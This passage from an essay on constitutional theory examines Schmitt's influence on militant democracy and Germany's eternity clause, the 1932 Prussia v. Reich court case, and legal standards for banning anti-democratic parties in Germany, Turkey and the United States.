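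Habermas can still call the result illegitimate, because citizens did not form their views in a free discussion. But the people who agree with him have few ways to reach anyone else. The danger is greater if, as he argues, private and public autonomy depend on each other, because a government can then damage both together. People without a free press find it hard to defend their rights, including the rights they would need to restore a free press.

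In the lectures, Habermas treats civil disobedience as a limiting case in which moral argument moves outside the legal form. This gives citizens a way to act when official channels fail, though it does not make success likely. His standard is more useful for detecting a loss of legitimacy early. A lawyer who looks only at the postponement statute has nothing to object to until the bill appears, whereas Habermas would have seen the government's claim to rightful power weaken when the first broadcaster lost its licence.

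He does not say how much distortion a democracy can suffer before its citizens may stop obeying. Wealthy owners and political parties influence public debate everywhere, so no existing state fully meets his standard. A government could also turn the standard against its critics. The government in the example already says that foreigners have corrupted the debate, and it could close opposition newspapers on the same ground.

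## Did Schmitt anticipate militant democracy?

From 1928 Carl Schmitt argued that every constitution has a core that no parliamentary majority may remove, even by correct procedure. In 1949 West Germany adopted an eternity clause, Article 79(3), to protect such a core. By then Schmitt had served the Nazi regime, whose return the clause's drafters wanted to prevent, and scholars still disagree about whether he was a founder of militant democracy.

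*Intolerant Democracies* (Fox and Nolte, 1995), a study of how far international law lets democracies exclude their enemies, traces militant democracy to Schmitt. According to Kouroutakis, Fox and Nolte read Schmitt as holding that democracy rests on a choice of values, which neither requires nor allows it to abolish itself. The political theorist Benjamin Schupmann reads Schmitt's Weimar writings as a theory of "constrained democracy", in which the constitution stops elected parties from lawfully amending away its liberal principles. David Dyzenhaus, John McCormick and William Scheuerman doubt that Schmitt wanted to save the Weimar Republic. According to Croce, they think his theory favoured rule by plebiscite and would have opened the way to a totalitarian leader.

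Both sides could be partly right. Schmitt's argument may resemble militant democracy without having influenced it, or it may have influenced people whose aims he did not share.

### What parliament could not amend

In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), Schmitt distinguished the constitution, meaning the people's basic decision about their form of political life, from constitutional laws, the many other provisions in the same document. For Weimar Germany, the basic decision included democracy, the republic, a federal structure, parliamentary government, basic rights and the separation of powers. One of the other provisions gave civil servants the right to see their personnel files. Under Article 76, two-thirds of the Reichstag could repeal that right, but on Schmitt's reading they could not restore the monarchy.

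Schmitt supported this with an argument about the assembly that wrote the constitution in 1919. It decided by simple majority but required a two-thirds majority for later changes. If it had been an ordinary parliament, a bare majority in one parliament would have bound all later ones, even though the same people elected them in the same way. Schmitt thought this absurd and unjust. He concluded that the assembly must have exercised a different power, the people's power to make a constitution, which no later parliament had.

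The argument explains why a founding assembly may bind later parliaments, but not why it could not have given them all its power. Anschütz thought Article 76 did this, and Croce reports that the drafters wanted to leave future generations free to change the basic structure of their community. Schmitt could reply that the power belongs to the people and cannot pass to a parliament. But he would then have to explain how anyone can know what the people decided in 1919 except from the text their representatives adopted.

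### From founding decisions to protected institutions

By 1932 Schmitt had changed his mind about what the constitution's core contained. In 1928 he had described the Weimar constitution as a jumble of party compromises. In *Legality and Legitimacy* he described it as two constitutions in one document, and he wanted lawyers to rank the second part, with its protected rights and institutions, above the rules for parliamentary lawmaking.

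In two essays of 1931 and 1932, Schmitt divided these protections into guarantees of private-law institutions, such as property and marriage, and guarantees of public ones, such as the professional civil service, local self-government and academic freedom. Croce argues that the public institutions mattered most to Schmitt because they had deep roots in German history and taught citizens shared values. Schmitt drew here on the French jurist Maurice Hauriou, who held that certain mostly unwritten principles stand above the text of a constitution.

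Schmitt excluded the constitution's social welfare guarantees from its core, and with them much of what the labour movement had won in 1919. The lawyer Dominik Rennert points this out in a collection by Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* The guarantees belonged to a bargain between classes, and Schmitt believed that organised parties could never produce a stable compromise. Rennert replies that Schmitt could have seen he was wrong by looking briefly at Germany's neighbours.

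Schmitt's 1928 theory would have protected the parliamentary system against a two-thirds majority. His 1932 theory would have protected the civil service against the same majority, but it treated parliamentary lawmaking as the part of the constitution that should give way.

### The July 1932 article

Shortly before the national election of July 1932, Schmitt also published "The Abuse of Legality" in the newspaper *Tägliche Rundschau*, using material from his book. He warned non-Nazi readers against voting for the Nazi Party as a lesser evil, because a majority would give it the means to change the constitution.

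This is good evidence that he did not want the Nazis to win, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he described the weakness of legality to help them exploit it. But an opponent of Hitler in 1932 could have given the same warning whether he wanted to preserve parliamentary democracy or replace it with a conservative dictatorship.

### How similar is the argument?

In the draft paper *Otto Kirchheimer & Militant Democracy*, Schupmann identifies three constitutional features of militant democracy: provisions that no majority can amend, restrictions on the political rights of antidemocrats, and a constitutional court with the final say. Schmitt's theory can be compared with each.

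Schmitt clearly anticipated the unamendable provisions. His 1928 list of fundamental decisions is close to what Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law protects, though that article does not entrench a parliamentary system as such.

The theory also provides a reason for restricting parties, which Otto Kirchheimer explained more clearly than Schmitt did. If a constitution permits every political goal, the state can object only to a party's methods, so it cannot restrict a party that keeps to lawful ones. Kirchheimer concluded in 1932 that banning a party for its goals presupposed something like Hauriou's higher principles. He and Nathan Leites added that only a constitution with "basically unalterable" norms could defend itself through such bans. Croce reports that Schmitt explicitly called for bans on both the Nazis and the Communists as necessary for the Republic's survival.

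Schmitt rejected the third feature because he wanted the president to guard the constitution. Croce quotes the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who sees the postwar system as combining the two rivals' ideas. In his view, Kelsen's constitutional court carries out Schmitt's strategy of denying some parties an equal chance.

Algeria in 1992 shows why the choice of guardian matters. According to Fox and Nolte, the Islamic Salvation Front won 189 of the 231 seats filled in the first round of a parliamentary election and was on course for the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution. Several of its leaders were openly hostile to multiparty democracy. The army took control, a security council cancelled the second round, and the police arrested large numbers of the party's members. A state of emergency was still in force three years later. The minister for human rights defended the intervention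 as a way to stop a democratic process from "killing democracy". That reasoning is close to the case for an eternity clause, but no independent body heard the party or limited what the army could do next.

In Schmitt's theory, parliament could not replace the constitution, but the people could, and he did not think they needed a legal procedure to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his earlier concept of a sovereign dictator, who sets aside the existing order and creates a new one in the people's name. Such a dictator cannot be formally authorised, because the old constitution no longer applies and the new one does not exist yet. A movement that failed to win two-thirds of the Reichstag could therefore claim to be carrying out a new founding decision by the people, and Schmitt offered no reliable test of whether they had made one.

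Schmitt's argument against abolishing a constitution by amendment is a forerunner of the eternity clause. It resembles militant democracy as a whole much less, because militant democracy also requires protection against rulers who claim to speak for the people.

### Loewenstein rejected Schmitt's limits

Karl Loewenstein, through whom one might expect Schmitt's influence to have passed, knew Schmitt's work well but disagreed with the main conclusion of *Constitutional Theory*. He discussed the book in his 1931 study of how constitutions change, *Erscheinungsformen der Verfassungsänderung* ("Forms of Constitutional Amendment"). Like Anschütz, he held that parliament could amend any part of the constitution and could even abolish it completely.

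Loewenstein was troubled that the Reichstag sometimes stretched, displaced or temporarily suspended a constitutional provision by passing a statute that left the constitution's wording unchanged. He wanted parliament to admit when it was amending the constitution and to use the required majority. These conditions make it easier for the public to see what parliament is doing, but they could not have stopped the Enabling Act, which expressly allowed the government's laws to depart from the constitution.

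Schmitt admired the study. In a 1931 letter to his editor, he wrote that it could put most full professors to shame, though he complained that its author had misunderstood his views on popular acclamation. Loewenstein also respected Schmitt's ability, which made him hold Schmitt's support for the Nazis against him all the more. In November 1945, while working for the occupation authorities in Berlin, Loewenstein wrote a report recommending that they treat Schmitt with the utmost severity.

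Croce finds that Loewenstein never abandoned the position he took in 1931. When Loewenstein discussed "institutional guarantees" in 1937, he meant only that bodies such as the Reichstag had to continue to exist, whereas Schmitt had meant the values that traditional institutions passed on. Croce therefore agrees that Schmitt had the more developed theory of what a constitution should protect, but denies that Loewenstein's programme was based on it. The evidence supports Croce, because the emergency measures Loewenstein recommended in 1937 came from laws that European parliaments had already passed, and he did not need a theory of unamendable principles to defend them.

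### Where did Article 79(3) come from?

If Schmitt influenced the Basic Law, he more likely influenced its eternity clause than its party ban. Croce accepts that Schmitt's theory helped lay the foundations for the Basic Law, as do many constitutional lawyers. But a similar idea in the Basic Law does not show that its drafters took it from him.

Schupmann's paper suggests that Schmitt's ideas may have reached West Germany's new constitution through Kirchheimer, who took up Schmitt's distinction between the constitution and constitutional laws. Kirchheimer at first used it to argue that the Weimar constitution contained no fundamental decision, but by 1932 he thought it contained one that the positivists had failed to recognise. He fled Germany and settled in the United States, and after the war he discussed the new constitution with other jurists, including his friend Carlo Schmid, whom Schupmann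 calls its principal architect. Schupmann says that the extent of Kirchheimer's influence is unclear. Even if Schmid listened to him, they may have talked about something other than limits on amendment.

The drafters also had closer models. Hesse's 1946 constitution forbade amendments that touched its democratic principles or its republican and parliamentary form, and Bavaria's, from the same year, forbade amendments contrary to its democratic principles. In August 1948 experts from the German states met at Herrenchiemsee to prepare a draft of the Basic Law, and they included a clause against amendments that would remove the free and democratic order. People who knew the French clause of 1884, or who had watched the Nazis use the amendment procedure in 1933, could have thought of such a clause without reading any theory.

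Vocabulary like Schmitt's would not prove that he influenced the drafters either. Several other opponents of positivism had tried to find limits on amendment in the Weimar constitution, and all of them had access to Hauriou's ideas. A drafter who spoke of principles above the written text might have been following Hauriou directly.

The most useful evidence would come from the papers of the people who wrote the clause. Historians would need to compare successive drafts with the working papers from Herrenchiemsee and the committee minutes of the Parliamentary Council, the assembly that adopted the Basic Law. They would look for a passage in which a drafter relied on Schmitt's distinction before the wording was settled, and then for a change in the text. The records behind the Hessian and Bavarian clauses also matter because Schmitt's influence could have entered there. Historians could use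 Schmid's correspondence with Kirchheimer to test the route Schupmann describes.

The absence of Schmitt's name from the official minutes would be weak evidence against his influence on the clause, because few politicians in 1948 would have wanted to cite him as an authority. Private letters, reading notes and annotated copies of *Constitutional Theory* could therefore be better evidence than speeches. Without such evidence, his influence is plausible but unproven.

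### What did Schmitt want to save?

*The Expendable Kronjurist* (Bendersky, 1979) provides the most sympathetic evidence about Schmitt's aims, drawing on his private papers and the file that the SS security service kept on him. Bendersky describes him as a conservative who accepted the Republic with reservations and feared extremists on both sides. Schmitt advised the circle around General Kurt von Schleicher, who was trying to keep the Nazis from taking power. Hitler's appointment disappointed Schmitt, and in early February 1933 he still hoped that Schleicher and the army would end Nazi rule.

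Yet Bendersky also says that Schmitt expected an authoritarian government, centred on the president, that would crush the extreme right and left. In 1932 Schmitt represented Franz von Papen's government in court after it had deposed Prussia's ministers, whose coalition included some of the Republic's most loyal parties. So even Bendersky, who defends Schmitt, does not present him as trying to restore parliamentary government. Loewenstein was willing to suspend democratic rights temporarily, but he wanted the parties that accepted democracy to govern again afterwards.

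Schmitt's theory of 1928 implied that the Reichstag had exceeded its power by passing the Enabling Act, but he described the Act as the victory of a national revolution as decisive as that of 1918. Mehring notes that he also called it a provisional constitutional law, while other jurists spoke, somewhat ambiguously, of a "legal revolution". On 1 April 1933 he joined Papen and Wilhelm Frick to work out the details of a law that let the chancellor appoint commissioners over the states, although in 1928 he had listed federalism among the constitution's fundamental decisions. He joined the Nazi Party on 1 May and soon declared the one-party state to be the state of the twentieth century.

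Schmitt's conduct in 1933 is weaker evidence about his aims in 1932 than it may seem. The Nazis were dismissing professors, and he had an incriminating record as Schleicher's adviser. Bendersky thinks that fear, ambition and a long-standing belief in obeying whoever could protect him all played a part. Dyzenhaus and Scheuerman, however, argue that his hostility to liberalism had already disposed him to support such a regime. Whichever view is right, his writings of 1932 and the governments he served suggest that he already wanted an authoritarian state and so did not share the purpose of militant democracy.

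Schmitt's later writings show how easily the diagnosis could serve another cause. In June 1934 Hitler had dozens of political opponents killed, including Schleicher. That August, in *The Führer Protects the Law* (1934), Schmitt defended the killings and repeated with approval Hitler's claim that the Weimar system had handed itself over to its enemies through neutral legality. Vagts (2012) explains in *Carl Schmitt's Ultimate Emergency* that Schmitt also claimed similar firmness against mutineers and socialists would have saved the German Empire in 1918. An empire, a republic and a dictatorship can all complain that neutral rules help their enemies. Kirchheimer was able to use the same complaint to defend democracy only because he also had reasons for thinking that democracy was worth defending.

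## Prussia versus Reich: a court faces a coup in legal form

Schmitt argued his theory in October 1932, when he helped defend the national government in the State Court, Germany's constitutional court in Leipzig. Three months earlier, the government had used the president's emergency powers to depose Prussia's ministers, who then sued. The judges had to decide whether a takeover was lawful when the people behind it could cite a valid article of the constitution.

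### The election and the caretaker government

Prussia contained almost two-thirds of Germany's people and territory. A coalition led by the Social Democrats had governed it for most of the years since 1920 and commanded about 90,000 police officers. In the state election of 24 April 1932 the coalition lost its majority. The Nazis won 162 of the 423 seats and the Communists won 57. Together they had a majority and could block any government, but they would never form one with each other.

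Under the absolute-majority rule of 12 April, a candidate now needed 212 votes to take office. The Nazis and Hugenberg's nationalists had 193 between them, against about 160 for the Social Democrats and the Centre. That could have been enough under the old rule. The Nazis could have reached 212 with the Centre's 67 votes, but they wanted to govern alone, so Otto Braun's coalition stayed on as a caretaker. Bavaria, Saxony and several other states also had caretaker governments, which the national government left in place.

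### The decrees of 20 July

Franz von Papen, chancellor from June, led a cabinet of right-wing aristocrats. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, attributes its strategy to General Schleicher, the defence minister, who hoped to remove the Social Democrats from power, crush the Communists, and then tame Hitler by drawing him into an authoritarian government. In June the cabinet lifted the ban on the Nazi stormtroopers but kept the ban on their Communist counterpart. Two weeks later it prohibited the states from banning Nazi organisations. The street fighting that followed killed 99 people.

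Hindenburg signed a decree against Prussia on 14 July and left the date blank. On 17 July a battle in Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg, killed 17 people, and three days later Papen, the chancellor, used the decree. The two-section *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932) made the chancellor commissioner for Prussia while it was in force and set no end date. It let him remove the Prussian ministers and take over their duties. A second decree suspended basic rights in Berlin and Brandenburg and put the police there under Schleicher.

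Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, told Papen that he would yield only to force. That afternoon he let a newly appointed police chief and two officers lead him out of his ministry. The next day Prussia went to court and asked for an injunction. The judges refused it on 25 July because it would have pre-empted their final decision.

The Reichstag could also have revoked the decree. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte* (2024) lists a motion by the Social Democrat Rudolf Breitscheid and his colleagues to repeal it. But Hindenburg dissolved the newly elected Reichstag on 12 September, two weeks after it first met, and the decree stayed in force.

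### Why the legal ground mattered

The decree cited both powers that Article 48 gave the president. Article 48(1), on federal execution, required the government to prove that Prussia had failed in its duties to the Reich. Article 48(2), on public order, required only that order had seriously broken down, whoever was to blame. Prussia could therefore answer an accusation under Article 48(1) by showing that its police had done their job, but this would not necessarily defeat a claim under Article 48(2).

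Vinx notes in *The Guardian of the Constitution* that the short decree accused Prussia of breaking its legal duties without naming a single breach. Papen supplied the accusation himself, saying that Prussia's Social Democrats were working with the Communists and treating the Nazis unfairly. He relied mainly on Article 48(1).

Schmitt wanted the court to read the two paragraphs together. He argued that both protected the unity of the Reich, so the president could force a state to follow national policy while taking whatever steps he thought necessary to restore order. Hermann Heller, who appeared for the Social Democrats in the Prussian parliament, also linked the paragraphs but drew the opposite conclusion. If Prussia was willing and able to keep order, he said, the president had no need to depose its government under either.

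### Schmitt's book in court

The hearing opened on 10 October under the court's president, Erwin Bumke, and lasted six days. A Social Democratic newspaper headlined its report *Geht Macht vor Recht?* (1932), or "Does might come before right?" Bavaria and Baden had joined the case because they feared the Reich president could do the same to them.

Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant who spoke for the Prussian government, quoted Schmitt's new book in his opening address. Schmitt had written that it was suicidal for a parliamentary democracy to keep the path to power equally open to a party that meant to destroy it. Brecht argued that the Nazis intended to keep power forever once they had it, so Prussia had been right to use every lawful means to keep them out. He could cite President Hindenburg, who in August had refused to give Hitler full control of the government on the ground that the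 Nazis would use it one-sidedly.

Schmitt answered with a question from the same book, which was who decides which party is the enemy. He said that no party to the conflict could decide this fairly and that an independent government had to do it. He meant Papen's cabinet, which he considered independent because it did not owe its position to parliament. Heller pointed out that the cabinet therefore had no mandate from the Reichstag.

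Schmitt's reply is effective against Brecht, because Prussia's governing parties had changed the rules to keep a rival out. It is at least as effective against Papen. His cabinet had let the Nazi stormtroopers back onto the streets, kept their Communist opponents banned, and then treated the resulting violence as a reason to take over Prussia, which the cabinet's opponents governed. In Schmitt's terms, the cabinet was using the political premium that comes with holding office.

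Hans Peters, a Berlin law professor and Centre Party member, rejected Schmitt's view that lawyers should interpret the constitution to suit the situation. He objected that Schmitt was putting his own value judgments into the text and then drawing legal conclusions from them, which would make almost anything possible. Peters said that people are entitled to know in advance what the law permits, and that legal rules exist to protect the weak against the strong precisely when difficulties arise. This is close to Schmitt's own reason for valuing the equal chance, because an outvoted minority has little reason to obey if the people in power can reinterpret the rules whenever a crisis suits them.

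In his closing statement in *Prussia contra Reich*, Schmitt argued that the deposed ministers no longer represented Prussia. If the president had validly appointed a commissioner, then the commissioner spoke for the state, and the ministers could appear in court only through a procedural fiction. Schmitt compared them to a fox that has charge of a henhouse and invokes the garden's independence when someone tries to remove it. He accepted that the court guarded the constitution in judicial matters but, as in his dispute with Kelsen, left political decisions such as this one to the president, within certain limits.

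This argument would allow a takeover to remove the people best placed to challenge it. The court rejected the argument, at least for the purposes of the lawsuit, and held that the ministers in office on 20 July could represent Prussia.

### The judgment of 25 October

Kemberger Zeitung's *Der Leipziger Spruch* (1932) printed the ruling and a summary of Bumke's reasons. The judges rejected the case under Article 48(1), holding that Prussia was not responsible for misconduct by subordinate officials, that the rule change of 12 April breached no duty to the Reich, and that Severing's public criticism of the national government had not gone too far.

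The judges thought it obvious that order had broken down within the meaning of Article 48(2). They held that the president could use any constitutional means he thought suitable, including putting all the powers of the Reich and Prussia in the same hands. In their view, it made no difference whether the national government had helped cause the disorder.

But the government had gone further than suspending the ministers. In a letter, Papen had addressed Braun as the former prime minister, which the judges took as evidence that he meant the removal to be permanent. They allowed only a temporary transfer of powers and divided the government of Prussia in two.

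| Power | Who held it after the judgment |
|---|---|
| Running the ministries and the police | The commissioner |
| Appointing officials | The commissioner |
| Casting the Prussian government's votes in the Reichsrat | The deposed ministers |
| Speaking for Prussia in the Reichstag | The deposed ministers |
| Dealing with the Prussian parliament and other states | The deposed ministers |

The Reichsrat mattered to every state, and the judges said that suspending Prussia's votes there would paralyse it, while giving them to a commissioner would weaken the other states against the national government. But they refused to say in general which measures Article 48 could never justify, because they regarded the states' interest in an answer as political.

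Both sides claimed victory. The Spectator's *German Election Prospects* (1932) treated the verdict as a sign that even Article 48 had limits, while Northern Advocate's *Reich and Prussia* (1932) reported that the verdict had legalised "three distinct governments, side by side". The Kemberger Zeitung pointed out that the commissioner's office could now instruct local officials to do one thing and, an hour later, Severing's representative could tell the Prussian parliament the opposite.

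The chronology *October 1932* records that in practice the commissioners carried on as before. Braun's cabinet met every week but had no police and no control over the administration. The judges had also warned that the president could act against the ministers under Article 48(1) if they used their remaining rights in breach of their duties to the Reich.

### Why the court did not go further

Legal doctrine explains part of the outcome. Article 48(2) did not define "necessary", and the Reichstag had never passed the statute intended to regulate the president's powers in detail. President Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat, had also set a precedent by removing the government of Saxony in 1923. Hans Kelsen, who published an analysis of the judgment, thought the constitution's framers had meant to limit the president to restoring order in a narrow sense but had failed to write this into the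 text.

Kelsen nevertheless found the judgment contradictory. He saw no principled reason to protect Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat while letting the president take over its whole administration, and he did not see how ministers without officials could represent a state. Dyzenhaus criticises Kelsen for then excusing the court by blaming the constitution's technical defects. On Kelsen's own theory, the judges could validly have annulled the decree or upheld all of it. If so, doctrine alone cannot explain why they ruled as they did.

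*Justifying Injustice*, a study of legal theory in Nazi Germany, lists the lack of a constitutional court with clear powers of review among the weaknesses that contributed to democracy's collapse. This explanation fits the Prussian case less well than Weimar as a whole, because Article 19 of the constitution gave the State Court authority over disputes between the Reich and a state, and the court used that authority to check whether the conditions of Article 48 were met.

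Deference to the president fits the judges' reasoning better. They examined Severing's statements closely to decide whether Prussia had failed in its duties, but did not ask whether Hindenburg needed to replace every minister to restore order. They also held that Papen answered only to Hindenburg for how he treated the ministers. Prussia's lawyers may have made deference easier. Brecht assured the court that his side did not question the president's integrity, whereas Heller accused Papen's cabinet of a deal with the Nazis. Bumke exploited this difference.

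The judges also could not enforce their decisions. Article 19 made the president responsible for carrying out the court's judgments, so Hindenburg would have had to enforce any ruling against his own decree. This may have encouraged a compromise, but it cannot explain the whole judgment, because the judges ruled against the government on the Reichsrat, and Hindenburg could have ignored that ruling just as easily.

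The Prussian government's decision not to resist made enforcement harder still. Social Democratic leaders had decided on 16 July to avoid anything that might start a civil war. Severing's police would have faced an army of 100,000, and with more than five million people out of work, a general strike seemed hopeless. Otto Klepper, the Prussian finance minister, recalled that Papen had seemed very uncertain on 20 July and that the order to the army went out only after it was clear that Severing would not fight. Even if Klepper was right, the police might still have lost if they had resisted.

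Brecht later wrote that the ministers went to court "to force Hindenburg back within constitutional bounds". But by October the commissioners had replaced many republican officials and police commanders, so Braun could not simply have resumed control if he had won. The court's refusal to grant an injunction in July therefore greatly limited what any later judgment could achieve.

### What a full ruling could have changed

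Dyzenhaus accepts that a ruling for Prussia might have had little direct effect. He thinks it would still have damaged the appearance of legality, which Papen, Schleicher and Hindenburg all wanted to keep, and would have made Hitler's takeover look more dubious.

Annulling the decree could also have made that takeover harder. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, commissioners already ran Prussia, and Hermann Göring, as a commissioner, took charge of its interior ministry and therefore its police. If the court had annulled the decree, Hitler's coalition would first have had to depose Braun's ministers again, in open defiance of the judgment, and officials who wanted to resist could have relied on it.

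The fate of the ruling on the Reichsrat suggests that few would have done so. Hindenburg overrode the ruling by decree in February 1933, and the Reichsrat still approved the Enabling Act unanimously. The court announced its last decisions that February, without ruling on Prussia's new complaint.

A full ruling would probably have mattered most between October and January, while Hitler was still in opposition. Braun's ministers could have reclaimed the police and begun to reinstate the commanders Papen had removed. But they would still have been caretakers, and the Nazis and the Centre together had enough seats to replace them lawfully at any time.

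## When to act against an anti-democratic party

In May 1928 the Nazi Party won 2.6 per cent of the vote and 12 seats in the Reichstag. By the end of July 1932 it had 37 per cent and 230 seats, and Prussia, the state most willing to act against it, had just lost control of its police. A ban would have been easy to enforce in 1928, when few people saw a need for one. The need was much clearer by 1932, but the government would have had to enforce a ban on a party backed by more than a third of voters.

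An early ban can be lifted too soon. German authorities outlawed the Nazi Party after Hitler's failed putsch in November 1923, but Bavaria let him refound it in February 1925, when he promised to respect the law and the movement looked finished.

Courts have mostly dealt with timing by asking how likely the party is to succeed. Their standards range from requiring no prospect of success to requiring imminent harm.

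### From the first German bans to potentiality

West Germany's Constitutional Court banned the Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in October 1952, eleven months after the government applied. Former Nazis led the party, which had won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony the year before. The judges concluded from its leadership, structure and programme that it was a successor to the Nazi Party, and they did not make its chances of success a condition for the ban.

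The case against the Communist Party (KPD) took almost five years. The party had won 5.7 per cent at the first federal election in 1949, but it fell to 2.2 per cent in 1953 and lost its seats. When the Court banned it in August 1956, the judges held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. This rule lets the state act while a ban is easy to enforce, but also suppress people who endanger nobody. The legal historian Alexander von Brünneck estimated in 1978 that prosecutors had opened more than 100,000 investigations of suspected communists between 1951 and 1968, and courts had convicted several thousand people.

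The Court abandoned the rule when the Bundesrat tried to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. An earlier attempt had collapsed in 2003 because the intelligence services had informants among the party's leaders. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) found that the NPD wanted to replace democracy with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and was working systematically towards that goal. The Court still refused the ban because the NPD did not meet the requirement of potentiality, as there were no "specific and weighty indications" that the party could succeed.

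To assess whether a party has the potential to achieve its anti-democratic aims, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court looks at its membership, money, organisation, election results, allies, public offices and methods. Violence is a strong sign of that potential in its own right, as is an atmosphere of fear that stops people from taking part freely in politics, even if only in one region. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and a single seat in the European Parliament, and no other party in the federal or state parliaments would work with it. The Court's summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), mentions the tiny village of Jamel as the only place where the party had achieved the local dominance it wanted.

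Potentiality is a low threshold. The judges said that success must be possible, but expressly rejected waiting until it is probable. They thought that waiting that long would defeat the purpose of the article, given how the Nazis rose. They also refused to add a proportionality test. The Court has to ban a party that meets the conditions, so it is up to the politicians who decide whether to apply for a ban to judge whether one is wise.

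The Court had hinted that parliament could create a milder penalty for parties like the NPD. Parliament did so in July 2017 by allowing such parties to be excluded from state funding, which does not require potentiality (some possibility that the party could achieve its aims). The first case took four and a half years and ended in January 2024, when the judges excluded the NPD, by then called Die Heimat ("The Homeland") (Federal Constitutional Court, *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding*, 2024). The party had already lost its entitlement to the money because it did so badly in the 2021 election.

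### A party already in government: Refah Partisi

Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the Welfare Party (Refah Partisi) in January 1998. Refah had the most seats in parliament and had led a coalition government from June 1996 to July 1997. Its leaders had spoken of introducing sharia and separate legal systems for different religious groups, and some members had talked of using force.

Refah complained to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that many of the speeches were years old and that in a year of government it had not proposed a single law to introduce an Islamic regime. Turkey answered that Refah had never governed alone and so had never had the chance. Moderation in a coalition may show that a party is harmless, or only that its partners held it back.

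A panel of seven judges upheld Refah's dissolution by one vote in 2001. The seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber upheld it unanimously in 2003, according to ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*. According to Lexploria's summary, they considered whether the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent", whether the party was responsible for its members' statements and acts, and whether these together amounted to a plan for an undemocratic society. They found the risk serious enough because Refah could soon have governed without a coalition partner. One poll had projected that it might win 67 per cent at the next general election, according to Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey*, although a forecast that far ahead is weak evidence.

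The Strasbourg court has said that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its programme, so its requirement that the danger be "imminent" is a loose one. Germany's Constitutional Court argued in 2017 that "potentiality" satisfies this requirement, because the Strasbourg court had also accepted bans on small regional parties that endorsed terrorism. Some lawyers think the European threshold is higher. The Strasbourg court also checks whether a ban is proportionate, which the German court does not. In 2016 it held that Turkey should not have dissolved a Kurdish party over a few members' statements, noting that Turkish law allowed the milder step of cutting the party's funds.

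### Gravity and imminence in American law

American courts have approached the problem through freedom of speech. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951) the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The main opinion adopted a test from the appeal judge Learned Hand, who had weighed "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" against the loss of free speech. Let *G* be the gravity of the harm, *p* its probability, and *C* the cost of the restriction needed to prevent it. The state may act when

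*p* × *G* > *C*

The formula allows early action against grave dangers, but it sets almost no minimum probability for acting. If the end of democracy counts as a harm of 1,000 and prosecuting a party's leaders as a harm of 5, a probability just above half a per cent is enough to justify prosecution. Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that American Communists were "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" whose wares remained unsold. But a judge who fears the harm enough can always answer that even a tiny risk is still too high.

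The Court set a much stricter rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a rally. The state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. This rule protects people with extreme opinions and no plan to act on them. It also protects a movement that plans to win an election and then abolish elections by lawful means, even if it is close to succeeding, because a lawful takeover involves no lawless action. Under *Brandenburg*, the state could have prosecuted the stormtroopers' violence but not a Nazi campaign speech promising to end the party system by constitutional amendment.

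### When the window closes

None of these tests includes the chance that a ban will work. Suppose a party grows by winning over voters at five elections, four years apart. Let *p* be the probability that it will abolish democracy if the state leaves it alone, and *e* the probability that a court will ban it and officials will enforce the judgment effectively. As invented figures, suppose abolishing democracy does 100 points of harm and a ban does 10, counting the lost rights and the risk of error. A ban is worthwhile if 100 × *p* × *e* is greater than 10.

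| Election | Vote share | *p* | *e* | Value of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 1% | 95% | 1 |
| Second | 10% | 8% | 90% | 7 |
| Third | 20% | 25% | 80% | 20 |
| Fourth | 30% | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| Fifth | 40% | 80% | 5% | 4 |

A ban does more good than harm only at the third and fourth elections. By the fifth, the party has allies in the police and the ministries, and too many people would ignore a court judgment banning it.

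The KPD rule would allow a ban at all five elections, and potentiality would allow one from about the second, when success is no longer far-fetched. The *Dennis* formula, which leaves out *e*, permits action from the third election onwards and supports it most strongly at the fifth, when a ban is least likely to work. A judge who waited until success was more likely than not would act only at the fifth.

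Legal proceedings further reduce the time available to act. If a case takes four years, an application made at the fourth election isn't decided until the fifth, which is too late. The government would have to apply by the third election, when the party has 20% of the vote and a 75% chance of never doing the harm.

The example also assumes that banning a large party does no more harm than banning a small one. If the harm rises by one point for each percentage point of the vote, the benefit of a ban equals its harm at the third election and is smaller at every other. People who agree about how dangerous a party is can still disagree about banning it, because they give different weight to excluding its voters.

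### What happens after a ban

Studies of past bans can test some of these assumptions, but there are few cases and governments do not choose their targets at random. After the SRP was banned, the remaining party closest to it politically won only 1.1 per cent of the vote in 1953. The ban may have helped keep that vote low, but so may the booming economy and the governing parties' success in winning over former Nazis. Italy let the neo-fascist MSI compete from 1948, and the party held seats in parliament for over four decades without overthrowing the republic.

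In *Are Bans on Political Parties Bound to Turn Out Badly?* (2007), Tim Bale compared Turkey, Spain and Belgium and found that bans need not backfire as critics predict. Spain dissolved Batasuna, the party linked to the Basque armed group ETA, in 2003. ETA ended its campaign in 2011, and the following year Spain's Constitutional Court allowed a successor party that rejected violence. Police action and the movement's exhaustion also helped end the campaign, so it is hard to say how much the ban achieved. In Belgium, after the courts convicted three associations of the Flemish nationalist Vlaams Blok of racism in 2004, the party reorganised under a new name and kept most of its leaders and voters.

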